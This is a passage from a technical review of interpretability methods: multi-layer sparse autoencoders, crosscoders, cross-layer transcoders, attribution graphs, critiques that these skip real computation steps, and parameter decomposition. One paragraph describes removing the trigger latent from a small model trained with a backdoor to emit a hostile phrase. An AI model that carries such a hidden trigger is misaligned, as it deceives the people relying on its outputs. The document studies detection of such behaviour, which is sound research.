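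However, a direction may not mean the same thing at every layer. Another dictionary entry responded to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)" at layer 8, but at layers 4 and 6 it responded to parts of that pattern, such as parentheses and numbers. Yun and colleagues describe the conversion feature as developing over several layers. It could equally be a multi-step circuit in which later layers combine simpler features that happen to lie in a similar direction.

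The multi-layer SAE in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* applies the same rule to newer models. It treats each layer's activation vector as a separate training example, so a latent has a single direction but can be active at some layers and inactive at others. The researchers expected latents to switch on at one layer and stay on. Across 10 million tokens, individual latents were active at many layers, but most were active at only one layer for any given token.

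They measured this with the variance of the layer at which a latent is active. A latent active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another has no variance on either token but a large variance overall. In their models, the variance on a single token was about 1 to 10% of a latent's overall variance.

Drift would explain much of this. If the direction for "French question" changes from layer to layer, a dictionary with fixed directions needs several latents for it, each active at a different depth. The researchers tried to correct for drift with the tuned lens, which learns one linear map per layer to translate that layer's activations into the form used by the last layer. Latents then stayed active over somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern didn't change, perhaps because one linear map can't correct the separate drift of thousands of overlapping features.

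The same researchers first tried something closer to a crosscoder, in which each latent covered all layers at once. They abandoned it because each latent had only one activation per token, so they could not see at which layers a feature was active. They also doubted that one set of latents should describe both early layers, which mostly represent the current token, and late layers, which represent much more of its context.

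A third approach is to train an SAE at each layer and match features between layers afterwards. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, did this for the roughly 300,000 SAE features of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model. They counted a feature as passed on if its activation correlated at 0.95 or higher with that of some feature at the next layer. One feature for panic and fear met this standard from layer 0 to layer 5. More than half of all features had no such match, and the share rose to 80% in later layers.

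The SAE at the next layer might have missed those features, so Balcells and colleagues looked for them in the part of the stream that it failed to reconstruct. They found no sign of them there and suggest that the features may have split or merged. Some features looked like logical combinations of earlier ones. A layer-2 feature for Estonia, for example, was active almost only when layer-1 features for the Baltic region and for place names were both active. A multi-step circuit would produce this pattern, but the evidence is correlational, and when the researchers switched features off, correlation only weakly predicted how much one feature affected another.

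The number of features found to span layers depends heavily on the rule for calling two features the same. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) reports that Balagansky and colleagues paired SAE features at different layers by the similarity of their weights and concluded that most features in the residual stream change relatively little. The disagreement with the correlation-based result may be smaller than it looks, because their method assigns every feature a partner, while a correlation threshold of 0.95 rejects many near matches.

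### Do crosscoder latents use all the layers they cover?

A latent with a large decoder norm at a layer helps to reconstruct that layer, but its activation may not depend on that layer, because the encoder has separate weights. The ICML 2026 paper *fmxcoders* measures reconstruction and dependence separately and reports that standard crosscoders largely fail to find features that depend on several layers.

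The first measure, norm coherence, is the sum of a latent's decoder norms divided by the largest of them. With eight layers, it runs from 1, when only one layer has a nonzero norm, to 8, when all layers have equal norms. Functional coherence applies the same formula to the encoder. The researchers set the crosscoder's input to zero one layer at a time and record the average proportional change in the latent's activation for each layer. They then divide the sum of these changes by the largest. If removing one layer changes the activation by 90% and removing any of the other seven changes it by 5%, functional coherence is 1.25/0.9, or about 1.4, compared with 8 if removing any layer changes the activation by the same proportion.

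A standard crosscoder trained on eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, a small open language model, had an average norm coherence above 7 and an average functional coherence of about 2. A typical latent's decoder norms were spread across nearly all the layers, but its activation depended mostly on one or two.

The proposed replacement, the fmxcoder, changes two things. A standard crosscoder has an independent weight for every combination of latent, layer and stream dimension. An fmxcoder builds these weights from a limited set of shared patterns. In its simpler form, the weight of latent i at layer l and dimension j is

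Σᵣ W_jr U_ir V_lr

where pattern r combines a direction (W), a profile over layers (V) and the amount that each latent uses of it (U). Changing one pattern during training changes many latents and layers together. The main version uses a more flexible factorisation of the same kind.

The second change is masking. During training, each layer's input has a 5% chance of being set to zero on any token, and the fmxcoder must still reconstruct all the layers. With eight layers, about a third of tokens lose at least one layer's input. Masking penalises latents that rely on a single layer.

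On Pythia-410M, factorisation without masking left functional coherence at about 2. Adding 5% masking roughly doubled it, and the researchers report that the gain requires both factorisation and masking. Latents with high functional coherence tended to represent meanings. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, a latent for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, while one for digits had 1.0. Their norm coherence was similar, at 6.7 and 5.8, so decoder norms alone would not have revealed the difference.

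To check this on a larger scale, the researchers asked a language model to label latents as semantic (united by meaning) or as surface patterns such as punctuation. The number of semantic latents in Gemma 2 2B rose from 405 with the standard crosscoder to 3,319 with the masked fmxcoder. In the other three models it increased by a factor of between 3 and 13, though surface patterns remained much more common in those models. The researchers warn that the labelling model doesn't always make this distinction reliably.

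They also tested how well the single best latent could identify properties of a text, such as its topic, its language or the sentiment of a review. The table gives average F1 scores, in per cent, over six such tasks.

| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder, no masking | fmxcoder, 5% masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
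| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The fmxcoder scored best without masking. On Pythia-410M, where the researchers varied masking systematically, more masking raised functional coherence but lowered F1 by up to 14 points. The unmasked fmxcoder improved the most over standard crosscoders, even though its latents still relied on one or two layers. The improvement therefore can't be due mainly to latents that draw on more layers, and must come mostly from the shared patterns.

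Fmxcoders reduced the squared reconstruction error of standard crosscoders by roughly 25 to 50%, and masking made little difference. On Gemma 2 2B, fmxcoders still had a higher error than separate SAEs, at 2.03 against 1.58.

Standard crosscoders had the largest reconstruction error on all four models, which seems to contradict the 18-layer experiment, but the two set-ups differ a great deal. Lindsey and colleagues penalized each latent according to its decoder norms and tuned dictionary size to the compute budget. The *fmxcoders* experiments fixed the dictionary at 16,384 latents, kept an average of 64 active per token, and did not penalize decoder norms. If the SAEs had the same limit, as the shared training settings suggest, each SAE could use an average of 64 latents per token for one layer, while a crosscoder had 64 for all eight.

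The missing penalty also affects the comparison of norms. Without it, training doesn't penalize a latent's decoder norm at a layer where the latent contributes little, which may be one reason norm coherence was so high. The latents in the 18-layer experiment had clear peaks, so the gap between decoder norms and functional dependence may be smaller there. The *fmxcoders* results also come from a single training run per variant.

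Even a perfectly measured functional coherence would not show how many layers compute a feature. Suppose layer 5 alone computes "French question" and the feature then persists unchanged through layer 12. For this same model, an encoder that reads the feature only from layer 8's output has a functional coherence of 1, while one that reads equally from all eight layers has a functional coherence of 8. Masking favours the second encoder because losing one copy of the feature affects it less, so training on masked inputs can raise functional coherence for features that only one layer computed.

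Functional coherence can also be low for a feature that several layers compute together. If layers 5 and 6 jointly compute "French question", an encoder can read the finished feature from only the residual stream after layer 6. The measure would be more informative for crosscoders trained on MLP outputs, which contain only what each layer adds. In the four-layer AND network, an encoder that averaged over all the neurons for a pair would have a functional coherence of about 4. The *fmxcoders* experiments covered only the residual stream.

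### What decoder norms can and cannot show

Training on MLP outputs would also make decoder norms more informative, but not enough to identify cross-layer superposition. The table shows the norms an ideal crosscoder would give "French question" in the invented example, ignoring any rescaling of the layers.

| Mechanism | Stream after layers 5 and 6 | MLP outputs of layers 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
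| Amplification | 0.4 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Redundancy, both layers write | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Multi-step circuit | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Cross-layer superposition | 0.4 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.6 |

On MLP outputs, the norms separate persistence and the multi-step circuit from the rest. Amplification and cross-layer superposition look the same as each other in both columns. Redundancy is also harder to recognise than it appears in the table, because only the ratio between a latent's norms is meaningful. Doubling all its norms and halving its activation leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Norms of 1 and 1 could therefore mean that each layer writes the whole feature or that each writes half.

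A norm near zero can also be misleading. Training may split a shared feature into two separate latents, because these can incur the same penalty as one shared latent. Researchers have studied this most closely in crosscoders that compare two models instead of two layers. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that latents which seem to belong to only one model can be artefacts of training, and proposes a check called latent scaling. The check finds the multiple β of a latent's contribution (its activation times its direction) that best fits the activations of the model where the latent seems to be absent. If the feature is present there at 0.8 of its strength on half of the tokens where the latent is active, β is 0.4, even if the decoder norm is near zero. The same check would work between layers, except that β would be too low for a feature whose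 direction changes from one layer to the other.

*ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to compare languages and historical periods, also trains a control crosscoder on data with no systematic difference between the conditions. It treats the real one as reliable only if it has at least twice as many condition-specific latents as the control. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reports that training across layers was quite sensitive to the initial size of the decoder weights.

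Patterns in the norms can be reproducible without detectably affecting the model's behaviour. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared a 4-billion-parameter model with a version trained further on mathematics. When they retrained the crosscoder from a different random start, the latents whose norms marked them as specific to the new version appeared again. Yet in 100 paired tests, removing those latents did not affect the task detectably more than a random change of the same size.

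Removing a latent that covers many layers is difficult. An analyst can subtract its contribution at one layer or at all of them, but with an acausal crosscoder, the analyst must first run the whole model to find out how active the latent is. An interpretability researcher tested this kind of subtraction on a small story-writing model trained to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Subtracting the trigger latent at any single layer except the last restored normal stories, but it worked best when the researcher subtracted twice the contribution computed by the decoder. For another latent, the best multiple ranged from 4 to 32 depending on the layer.

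## Do cross-layer transcoders reveal shared computation or skip real steps?

Unlike an acausal crosscoder, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) follows the order in which the model computes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used CLTs to graph the steps between a prompt and the next token. A single CLT feature can represent work that several layers share, but it can also merge steps that the model takes one after the other.

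### One encoder, many decoders

At each layer l, an encoder matrix reads the residual stream xˡ just before the MLP:

aˡ = JumpReLU(Wˡ_enc xˡ)

JumpReLU sets a number to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Every feature has one decoder vector for its own layer and a separate one for each later layer. The CLT's prediction of the MLP output at layer l adds up the contributions of all features that read layer l or an earlier layer:

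ŷˡ = Σₖ≤ₗ Wᵏ→ˡ_dec aᵏ

Training minimises the reconstruction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty:

Σₗ ‖yˡ − ŷˡ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖Wˡ_dec,i‖ aˡᵢ)

Here yˡ is the real MLP output, and ‖Wˡ_dec,i‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all of feature i's decoder vectors end to end. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty, and c sets how soon it levels off.

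Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The research model has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT covers 17 layers. The number of decoder vectors per feature falls from 17 at the first of these layers to one at the last, with an average of nine.

If layers 5 and 6 share the computation of "French question" and write 0.4 and 0.6, a single CLT feature can describe this correctly. It reads "French" and "question" before layer 5's MLP and has decoder vectors of length 0.4 and 0.6. But if layer 6 instead amplifies layer 5's output, the description is exactly the same, as it is with a crosscoder trained on MLP outputs.

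For the multi-step circuit, an accurate CLT needs a "question" feature at layer 5 and a "French question" feature at layer 6. But the clues that layer 5 uses, such as a question mark, are already in the stream before layer 5. One early feature might read those clues together with "French" and write "French question" directly into layer 6's output. The reconstruction could be just as good, but the second step would be missing.

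### From dictionary to attribution graph

Replacing all the MLP outputs with the CLT's predictions produces a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues compared its most likely next token with the original model's on varied text, using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the two models' top tokens matched about half the time. Errors in early layers feed into later ones, so the replacement model is too unreliable to explain a particular answer.

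A local replacement model, built to study one prompt, copies the attention weights and LayerNorm divisors from the original model's run on that prompt. At every layer and token, it also adds a fixed error term equal to whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct. Its output therefore matches the original's exactly. This match is no evidence that the features are right, because even a very poor CLT would produce it, with larger error terms.

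The attribution graph describes the local replacement model. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. As with ordinary transcoders, the direct edge between two features at the same token is the first feature's activation multiplied by a dot product. Here, the dot product uses the sum of the first feature's decoder vectors at the layers in between.

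Suppose a "French question" feature reads from layer 5 and has an activation of 2, and a "reply in French" feature reads from layer 8. If the first feature's decoder vectors for layers 5, 6 and 7 have dot products of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 with the second feature's encoder vector, the edge between them is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The graph shows only this total, not how much each layer contributed. Further paths run through the attention heads, whose weights stay fixed. The edges into a feature add up to the input of its JumpReLU.

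Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two main paths to "basketball". One starts at "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, and the other starts at the name and promotes basketball. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" group in the original model, the score for "basketball" fell sharply but the other group changed much less, as expected if the paths are parallel.

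### Shorter paths than per-layer transcoders give

On the 18-layer model, the largest CLT had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% with 88 features active per token. Separate transcoders for each layer need a new feature each time an MLP writes the same thing again. With the same total number of features, CLTs beat these per-layer transcoders on reconstruction, sparsity, ease of interpretation and agreement with the original model's output. But each CLT feature has many more parameters, and with equal training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others.

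Ameisen and colleagues also scored the graphs. Path length is the average number of steps from the input tokens to the output. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that doesn't come from error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens without ending at an error term. They give these figures alongside one example prompt each:

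| Measure | Example prompt | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to … | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness | Examiner interviews are available via … | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | Examiner interviews are available via … | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The large gap in replacement scores may come almost entirely from the shorter paths. If 80% of the influence survives each step, about 60% survives 2.3 steps. If 78% survives each step, about 40% survives 3.7 steps. These results are close to the scores in the table, although the path lengths come from a different prompt. A dictionary that skipped real steps would score higher for the same reason, so a high replacement score doesn't show that the short paths are right.

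In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph contains a path of seven features that all represent Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaces this chain with features at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read and avoids a problem with long chains, where one missing feature stops the analyst from tracing further back.

Such chains plausibly arise because the residual stream grows with depth in this model too, so an old feature shrinks relative to everything newer unless later layers write it again. Those layers perform real computation, but they repeat a known feature, so an analyst loses little by treating the chain as one item.

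The same graph may also omit real steps. In the per-layer version, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model works as the per-layer version does, the CLT is unfaithful to its mechanism here.

CLTs don't always reproduce a model better. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compared both kinds of dictionary on an image model and found very similar accuracy when either replaced the MLPs. Both came close to the original model when they replaced only late layers, but did much worse when they replaced every layer for every part of the image. The researchers chose the CLT for the rest of the study because it makes contributions between layers explicit, which is useful only if those contributions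 match the model's own steps.

### Do the graphs predict what the model does?

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by removing features from the original model and measuring how later features changed. On 20 prompts, the size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the graph orders the effects perfectly.)

They also disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the squared difference between them was about 0.4 of the size of the effect. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers, and the largest dictionaries did slightly worse on direction. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar scores. Their error was smaller one layer after the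 disturbance, but in the largest ones it then grew a little faster. On this test, the CLT was not clearly more or less faithful than per-layer transcoders, despite its shorter paths.

The experiments on individual graphs are a weaker check. To suppress a CLT feature, Ameisen and colleagues changed its contribution to the MLP outputs over a range of layers and held those outputs fixed. This avoids counting the same effect twice, because the feature's contribution at layer 3 may partly result from its contribution at layer 2. But it also makes the direct edges almost certain to pass, so, as they point out, only the later knock-on effects provide a real test. They usually changed several features at once and reported the range of layers with the largest effect.

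The graphs also leave out other parts of the computation. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph can show that a head copied the name "Sally" from earlier in the text but not why the head attended to it. On an obfuscated request for malware, nearly all the nodes at the request's tokens were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data could use a different mechanism from the model's. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread illustrates the same point for transcoders in general, using a network that computes absolute values. Two neurons are enough for each number, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder might instead use a feature to memorize the answer for an input that recurs often in its training data.

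### A two-step circuit rebuilt in one step

Georg Lange and Rick Goldstein make the most direct criticism of CLTs in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. They tested a CLT on a network whose weights they had set by hand, so they knew the steps it computed. The paper grew out of a one-week research sprint and appeared at ICML in 2026. Kat Dearstyne and Kamal Maher ran some of the experiments on real language models in autumn 2025.

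The handmade network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is 1 or −1. The network has two MLP layers and no attention, and the four neurons in the first layer compute

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1; otherwise both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The only neuron in the second layer computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own dimension in the residual stream.

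Lange and Goldstein trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the eight each detect one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four each detect that a pair is equal and cancel unwanted contributions. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything perfectly, but their second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

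A single step is enough because so few inputs are possible. For example, ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15. Four such neurons, one for each true case, compute the answer directly from a, b, c and d. This lookup table quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added. With ten pairs instead of two, it would need 1,024 neurons, while the two-layer circuit would need 21. Lange and Goldstein accept that real models may have too many possible inputs for this kind of shortcut.

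The CLT's account of this network is wrong, because the second neuron needs the first layer's results and blocking the path between the layers breaks the network. Yet the usual way of suppressing a CLT feature would appear to confirm the wrong graph. For example, the feature for (1, −1, 1, −1) writes e and g at the first layer and i at the second. If an analyst suppresses it at both layers, as is usual, all three values disappear, as the graph predicts. But if the analyst suppresses it only at the first layer, the graph predicts that i will survive, because the feature writes i separately. In the real network i disappears, because the second neuron no longer receives e and g.

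The example proves that a CLT can skip a step, but it is weaker evidence that sparsity favours skipping. The network's own five neurons would make a perfect dictionary with an average of 1.25 active features per input (one of the four first-layer neurons, plus the second-layer neuron on a quarter of inputs), while the trained CLT used about two. It used fewer features on the four true inputs, where one feature replaced three neurons, but needed two or three on each of the others. The sparsity penalty also depends on decoder lengths, so the number of active features doesn't fully determine it, but training may have settled on a worse solution.

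### Why writing to more layers costs so little

Lange and Goldstein argue that, in general, extending an active feature to another layer adds less to a CLT's sparsity penalty than activating a new feature there. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and decoder vectors of length 1 at nine layers. Concatenated, these vectors have length √9 = 3. Nine separate features, each with one such vector, have a total length of 9. The crosscoder penalty of Lindsey and colleagues adds up the lengths layer by layer, so it is 9 in both cases.

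Each extra vector adds less to the penalty than the one before. A tenth vector adds only about 0.16, while a new feature would add 1. This holds whether the early feature replaces a later repetition of itself, as in the Copenhagen chain, or a new result that depends on an intermediate step. Some CLTs instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features and don't penalize decoder length, so writing to extra layers adds no penalty.

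This calculation leaves out the tanh in Anthropic's penalty, which could matter more than how the lengths are combined. The table shows the penalty for the same nine decoder vectors at different values of the activation times the constant c, without the overall weight λ.

| Activation × c | One feature, vectors joined | One feature, lengths added | Nine separate features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
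| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.85 |

In the first row, adding the lengths removes most of the advantage of a single feature. In the second, it makes no difference because the tanh has already levelled off. The penalty then depends on little more than the number of active features, so a feature that writes to nine layers is counted once.

One reader of the critique had tried adding the lengths while training CLTs on Qwen 3, a family of open language models. This made little difference to how active features were distributed over the layers, though it widened the range of decoder lengths and made c harder to tune. The tanh levelling off could explain this, but the reader described the trial only briefly in an online comment, without figures.

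### Signs of skipping in real models

Nobody knows a large language model's true circuits well enough to repeat the XOR test on one, so Lange and Goldstein looked for indirect signs. They trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small, both with 10,000 features and about 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, also trained jointly on a loss summed over all layers, had similar numbers of active features in every layer.

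A cross-layer transcoder's (CLT's) activity should skew somewhat towards early layers even if it skips no steps. If a feature first appears at the first layer and later MLPs keep rewriting it, it is active once in the CLT, at the first layer, but in per-layer transcoders it is active at every layer that rewrites it. The comparison shows that the CLT moves activity towards the start of the model, which it is partly meant to do, but it can't show how much of that activity comes from skipped steps. Lange and Goldstein concede that a feature that persists for ten layers can look identical to a shortcut past those layers.

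They also compared attribution graphs for Google's Gemma 2 2B on 60 prompts, split equally among memorised texts, sentences written for the test and ordinary internet text. For each layer, they calculated the share of the positive contribution to the most likely next token that came from features at or before that layer. This share rose roughly in a straight line with per-layer transcoders, whereas with a CLT nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers. However, the two dictionaries came from different research groups, so differences in training could explain some of the gap. A direct edge from an early CLT feature to the output also includes everything the feature writes in later layers, so an early origin doesn't mean that the model finished the computation early.

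The software licence case gives a more specific reason for concern. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT licence, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Just before "sell", the per-layer graph shows two groups of features. One promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "sale", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Together they make "sell" nearly certain.

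The verb-list features also activate outside this licence. They were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new texts containing verb lists and in none of 20 control texts. When Lange and Goldstein set the features to −0.7 times their normal strength, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention had a similar effect on a licence they had invented.

They found no counterpart to these features in the CLT. Its graph connects the "sell" features mostly to early features that represent individual tokens or are always active. An analyst using the CLT would conclude that the model had simply memorised the sentence, while one using the per-layer transcoders would conclude that the model used general knowledge of grammar and recalled the particular verb from memory. The two analysts would expect the model to behave differently if someone reworded the licence.

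The CLT may still be right, as Lange and Goldstein admit. The model could be looking up the memorised phrase, while the per-layer transcoders add a step that it doesn't perform. The intervention shows that the verb-list direction can change the model's output, and the new texts show that the direction responds to something real. Neither result proves that the direction is necessary for completing the licence. One commenter argued that this CLT had merely missed one middle-layer feature. Lange replied that the sparsity penalty encourages such omissions and said that more case studies were under way.

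Per-layer transcoders are themselves an uncertain standard. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether transcoders respond to small changes in their input the way the MLP does. They scored six sets of transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a sparse selection of the MLP's own neurons, and almost all of their score came from features that closely match single neurons.

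Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on a four-layer language model in which the number of features in use grew with dictionary size for both CLTs and per-layer transcoders, so neither gave a stable count. Ameisen and colleagues found a related problem in their CLTs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. When a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders disagree about a step, each may therefore have divided the computation differently from how the model does.

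### Does a skipped step matter if the predictions are right?

One commenter on the critique cared about a wrong circuit only if it led to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested testing the handmade network on values other than 1 and −1. If a is 1.5, b is −1.5, and c and d are both 1, then in the handmade network e is 2 and f, g and h are 0, so i is 1. The four-neuron lookup table described above gives 0, because even its closest match adds up to 3 + 0 − 3. The two mechanisms therefore disagree on this input, although they agree on all 16 inputs that the CLT saw in training.

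Lange welcomed the test but didn't accept it as a definition of faithfulness. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and no input would reveal the difference. Another reader thought that a dictionary with one layer of features could be faithful to the XOR network, since one layer can compute the whole function. Lange answered that a CLT is meant to show how the model solved the task, and that this model used two steps.

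The right standard depends on the analyst's goal. A shortcut is enough for predicting the model's answers, as long as it holds on the inputs that matter, but an analyst who wants to monitor or change an intermediate result needs to know that the result exists. In the XOR network, an analyst who trusted the CLT would see no reason to watch the connection between the layers, although cutting it changes the answer for every true case. The two standards also overlap in practice, because a circuit that omits a step will often mispredict the effects of intervening on that step, even if it predicts every answer correctly.

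### Possible fixes

Lange and Goldstein think the most promising change to try first is a penalty that adds up decoder lengths layer by layer. They had not trained a CLT with this penalty when they proposed it, and the Qwen 3 trial is the only reported attempt. If the penalty changed so little because of the tanh, either c would have to be small enough to keep most features on the rising part of the curve or, as the reader suggested, the loss would need a separate penalty on decoder length.

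Another proposal is a windowed CLT, whose features may write only to a few nearby layers. This would also require much less compute. In an 80-layer model, a full CLT has decoders for 3,240 pairs of layers, and a window of five layers reduces this to about 400. The compute that CLTs require is an obstacle to larger studies. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training CLTs and building attribution graphs, can store a model's activations so that repeated training runs don't have to recompute them.

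A window rules out only long jumps. The XOR network has just two layers, so any window that spans both allows the same shortcut. A window also brings back some of the duplication that CLTs were meant to remove. With a window of five layers, a feature that seven consecutive layers rewrite would need at least two CLT features. Each time Lindsey and colleagues widened the window in their crosscoder experiments, the loss improved, so a narrow window would probably worsen reconstruction for a given number of features.

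Two further proposals act on the activations. One penalises large differences between layers in the number of active features, which might cause a CLT to learn spurious features for layers that compute little. The other rewards CLT features whose activations correlate with those of real neurons at the same layer. That would help in the XOR network, where a single neuron computes the missing step. It would help less where computation is spread across neurons, as in the four-layer AND network, because no single neuron there correlates closely with an AND.

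## Can the weights of several layers be decomposed together?

Dictionaries are trained on a network's activations, so they can reproduce a layer's output without following the steps that produced it. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, with the aim that any one input requires only a few of them. A component can include weights from every layer, so a single component could in principle contain all the weights that compute "French question", whether they are in layer 5, layer 6 or both.

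Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, partly for this reason. They imagine a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The neurons that store this fact may be spread over several layers, but one set of weight values could still capture it. Removing that set should change nothing on inputs where the network doesn't use the fact.

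### What APD optimises

Let θ be a list of all the network's weights. Each component P_c is a list with an entry for every weight in every layer, though many entries may be zero. APD trains the components to be faithful, minimal and simple.

Faithfulness here means only that the components add up to the original weights, Σ_c P_c = θ. This is a much weaker requirement than faithfulness in an attribution graph, which means following the network's own steps. Braun and colleagues give the example of a set of unrelated expert networks, each good at one of the original network's tasks. Each expert is a component, and one last component is θ minus the sum of the experts. These components sum exactly to θ and each task needs only one expert, but no component describes how the original network works.

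Minimality means that few components account for the output on any one input. APD first estimates how much each component matters from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each weight changes. It then adds up the k components with the highest estimates, runs the network with the sum as its weights, and trains the components so that the output matches the original network's. In some experiments the hidden activations must match too, because different computations can give the same output.

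Ideally, the components that an input doesn't use would be removable in any combination, wholly or in part. The expert networks would fail this test, because leaving in a random selection of them would ruin the output. There are far too many combinations to check, so APD relies on its gradient estimates.

A component is simpler when the total rank of its matrices is lower. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it reads. Rank is not smooth enough to use in training, so APD instead penalises the strength of each direction raised to a power of at most 1.

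Minimality and simplicity together favour joining weights that are always used on the same inputs into one component. Suppose there are C components, and describing the strength of one rank-one piece takes α bits. If an input uses two such pieces, listing them as separate components takes 2 log₂ C + 2α bits. Listing them as one component takes log₂ C + 2α bits, which is log₂ C fewer, whether or not the pieces are in the same layer.

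Even so, Braun and colleagues concede that APD slightly favours single layers, because rank applies to one matrix at a time. If a function uses one rank-one piece each of an MLP's input and output matrices, its total rank is 2. If half of the neurons are moved to the next layer, the total is 4. An even split raises the penalty by about 46%, instead of doubling it, with the power of 0.9 used in their two-layer experiment. APD can't move the computation into one layer, as a cross-layer transcoder can, because its components must add up to the original weights. But components that span layers may be harder to find.

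### A hundred functions, fifty neurons, two layers

The main test was a small network trained to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, 25 in each of two MLPs. Each of its 100 inputs has a 1% chance of being a random value between −1 and 1, and is otherwise 0. For each input xᵢ, the network should output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). Each input has its own fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and the network reads the corresponding output along the same direction. The residual stream already carries xᵢ to the output, so the MLPs only have to add ReLU(xᵢ).

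Braun and colleagues measured a neuron's contribution to a function by multiplying its weight from the function's input by its weight to the function's output. Each function used several neurons, from both layers. APD could learn up to 200 components, and the ones it learned mostly matched single functions, using roughly the same neurons in both layers as the original network did.

The components matched the functions less cleanly than when all 50 neurons were in one layer. More components covered two functions, and some functions were split across several components. On average one input is active at a time, but k averaged 1.28, which left spare components that covered parts of functions. Lowering k to 1 reduced the splitting but produced more components that covered two functions. Limiting every component to rank one in each matrix almost eliminated both errors.

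They also built a two-layer network by hand, so its mechanisms were known. It computes four wave-shaped functions of one number, and a separate switch turns each function on or off. Each function has ten neurons of its own, typically spread over both layers, so its value is complete only after the last layer adds its part. The network's computation is spread across layers without superposition, because no neuron serves two functions. APD recovered the four functions approximately, but assigned some weights to the wrong component. They hand-picked the result they show from many runs, and small changes to the training settings often led to very different outcomes.

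### Smaller pieces that stay in one matrix

Every APD component is as large as the network, which limits the method to toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduce the cost by splitting each weight matrix separately:

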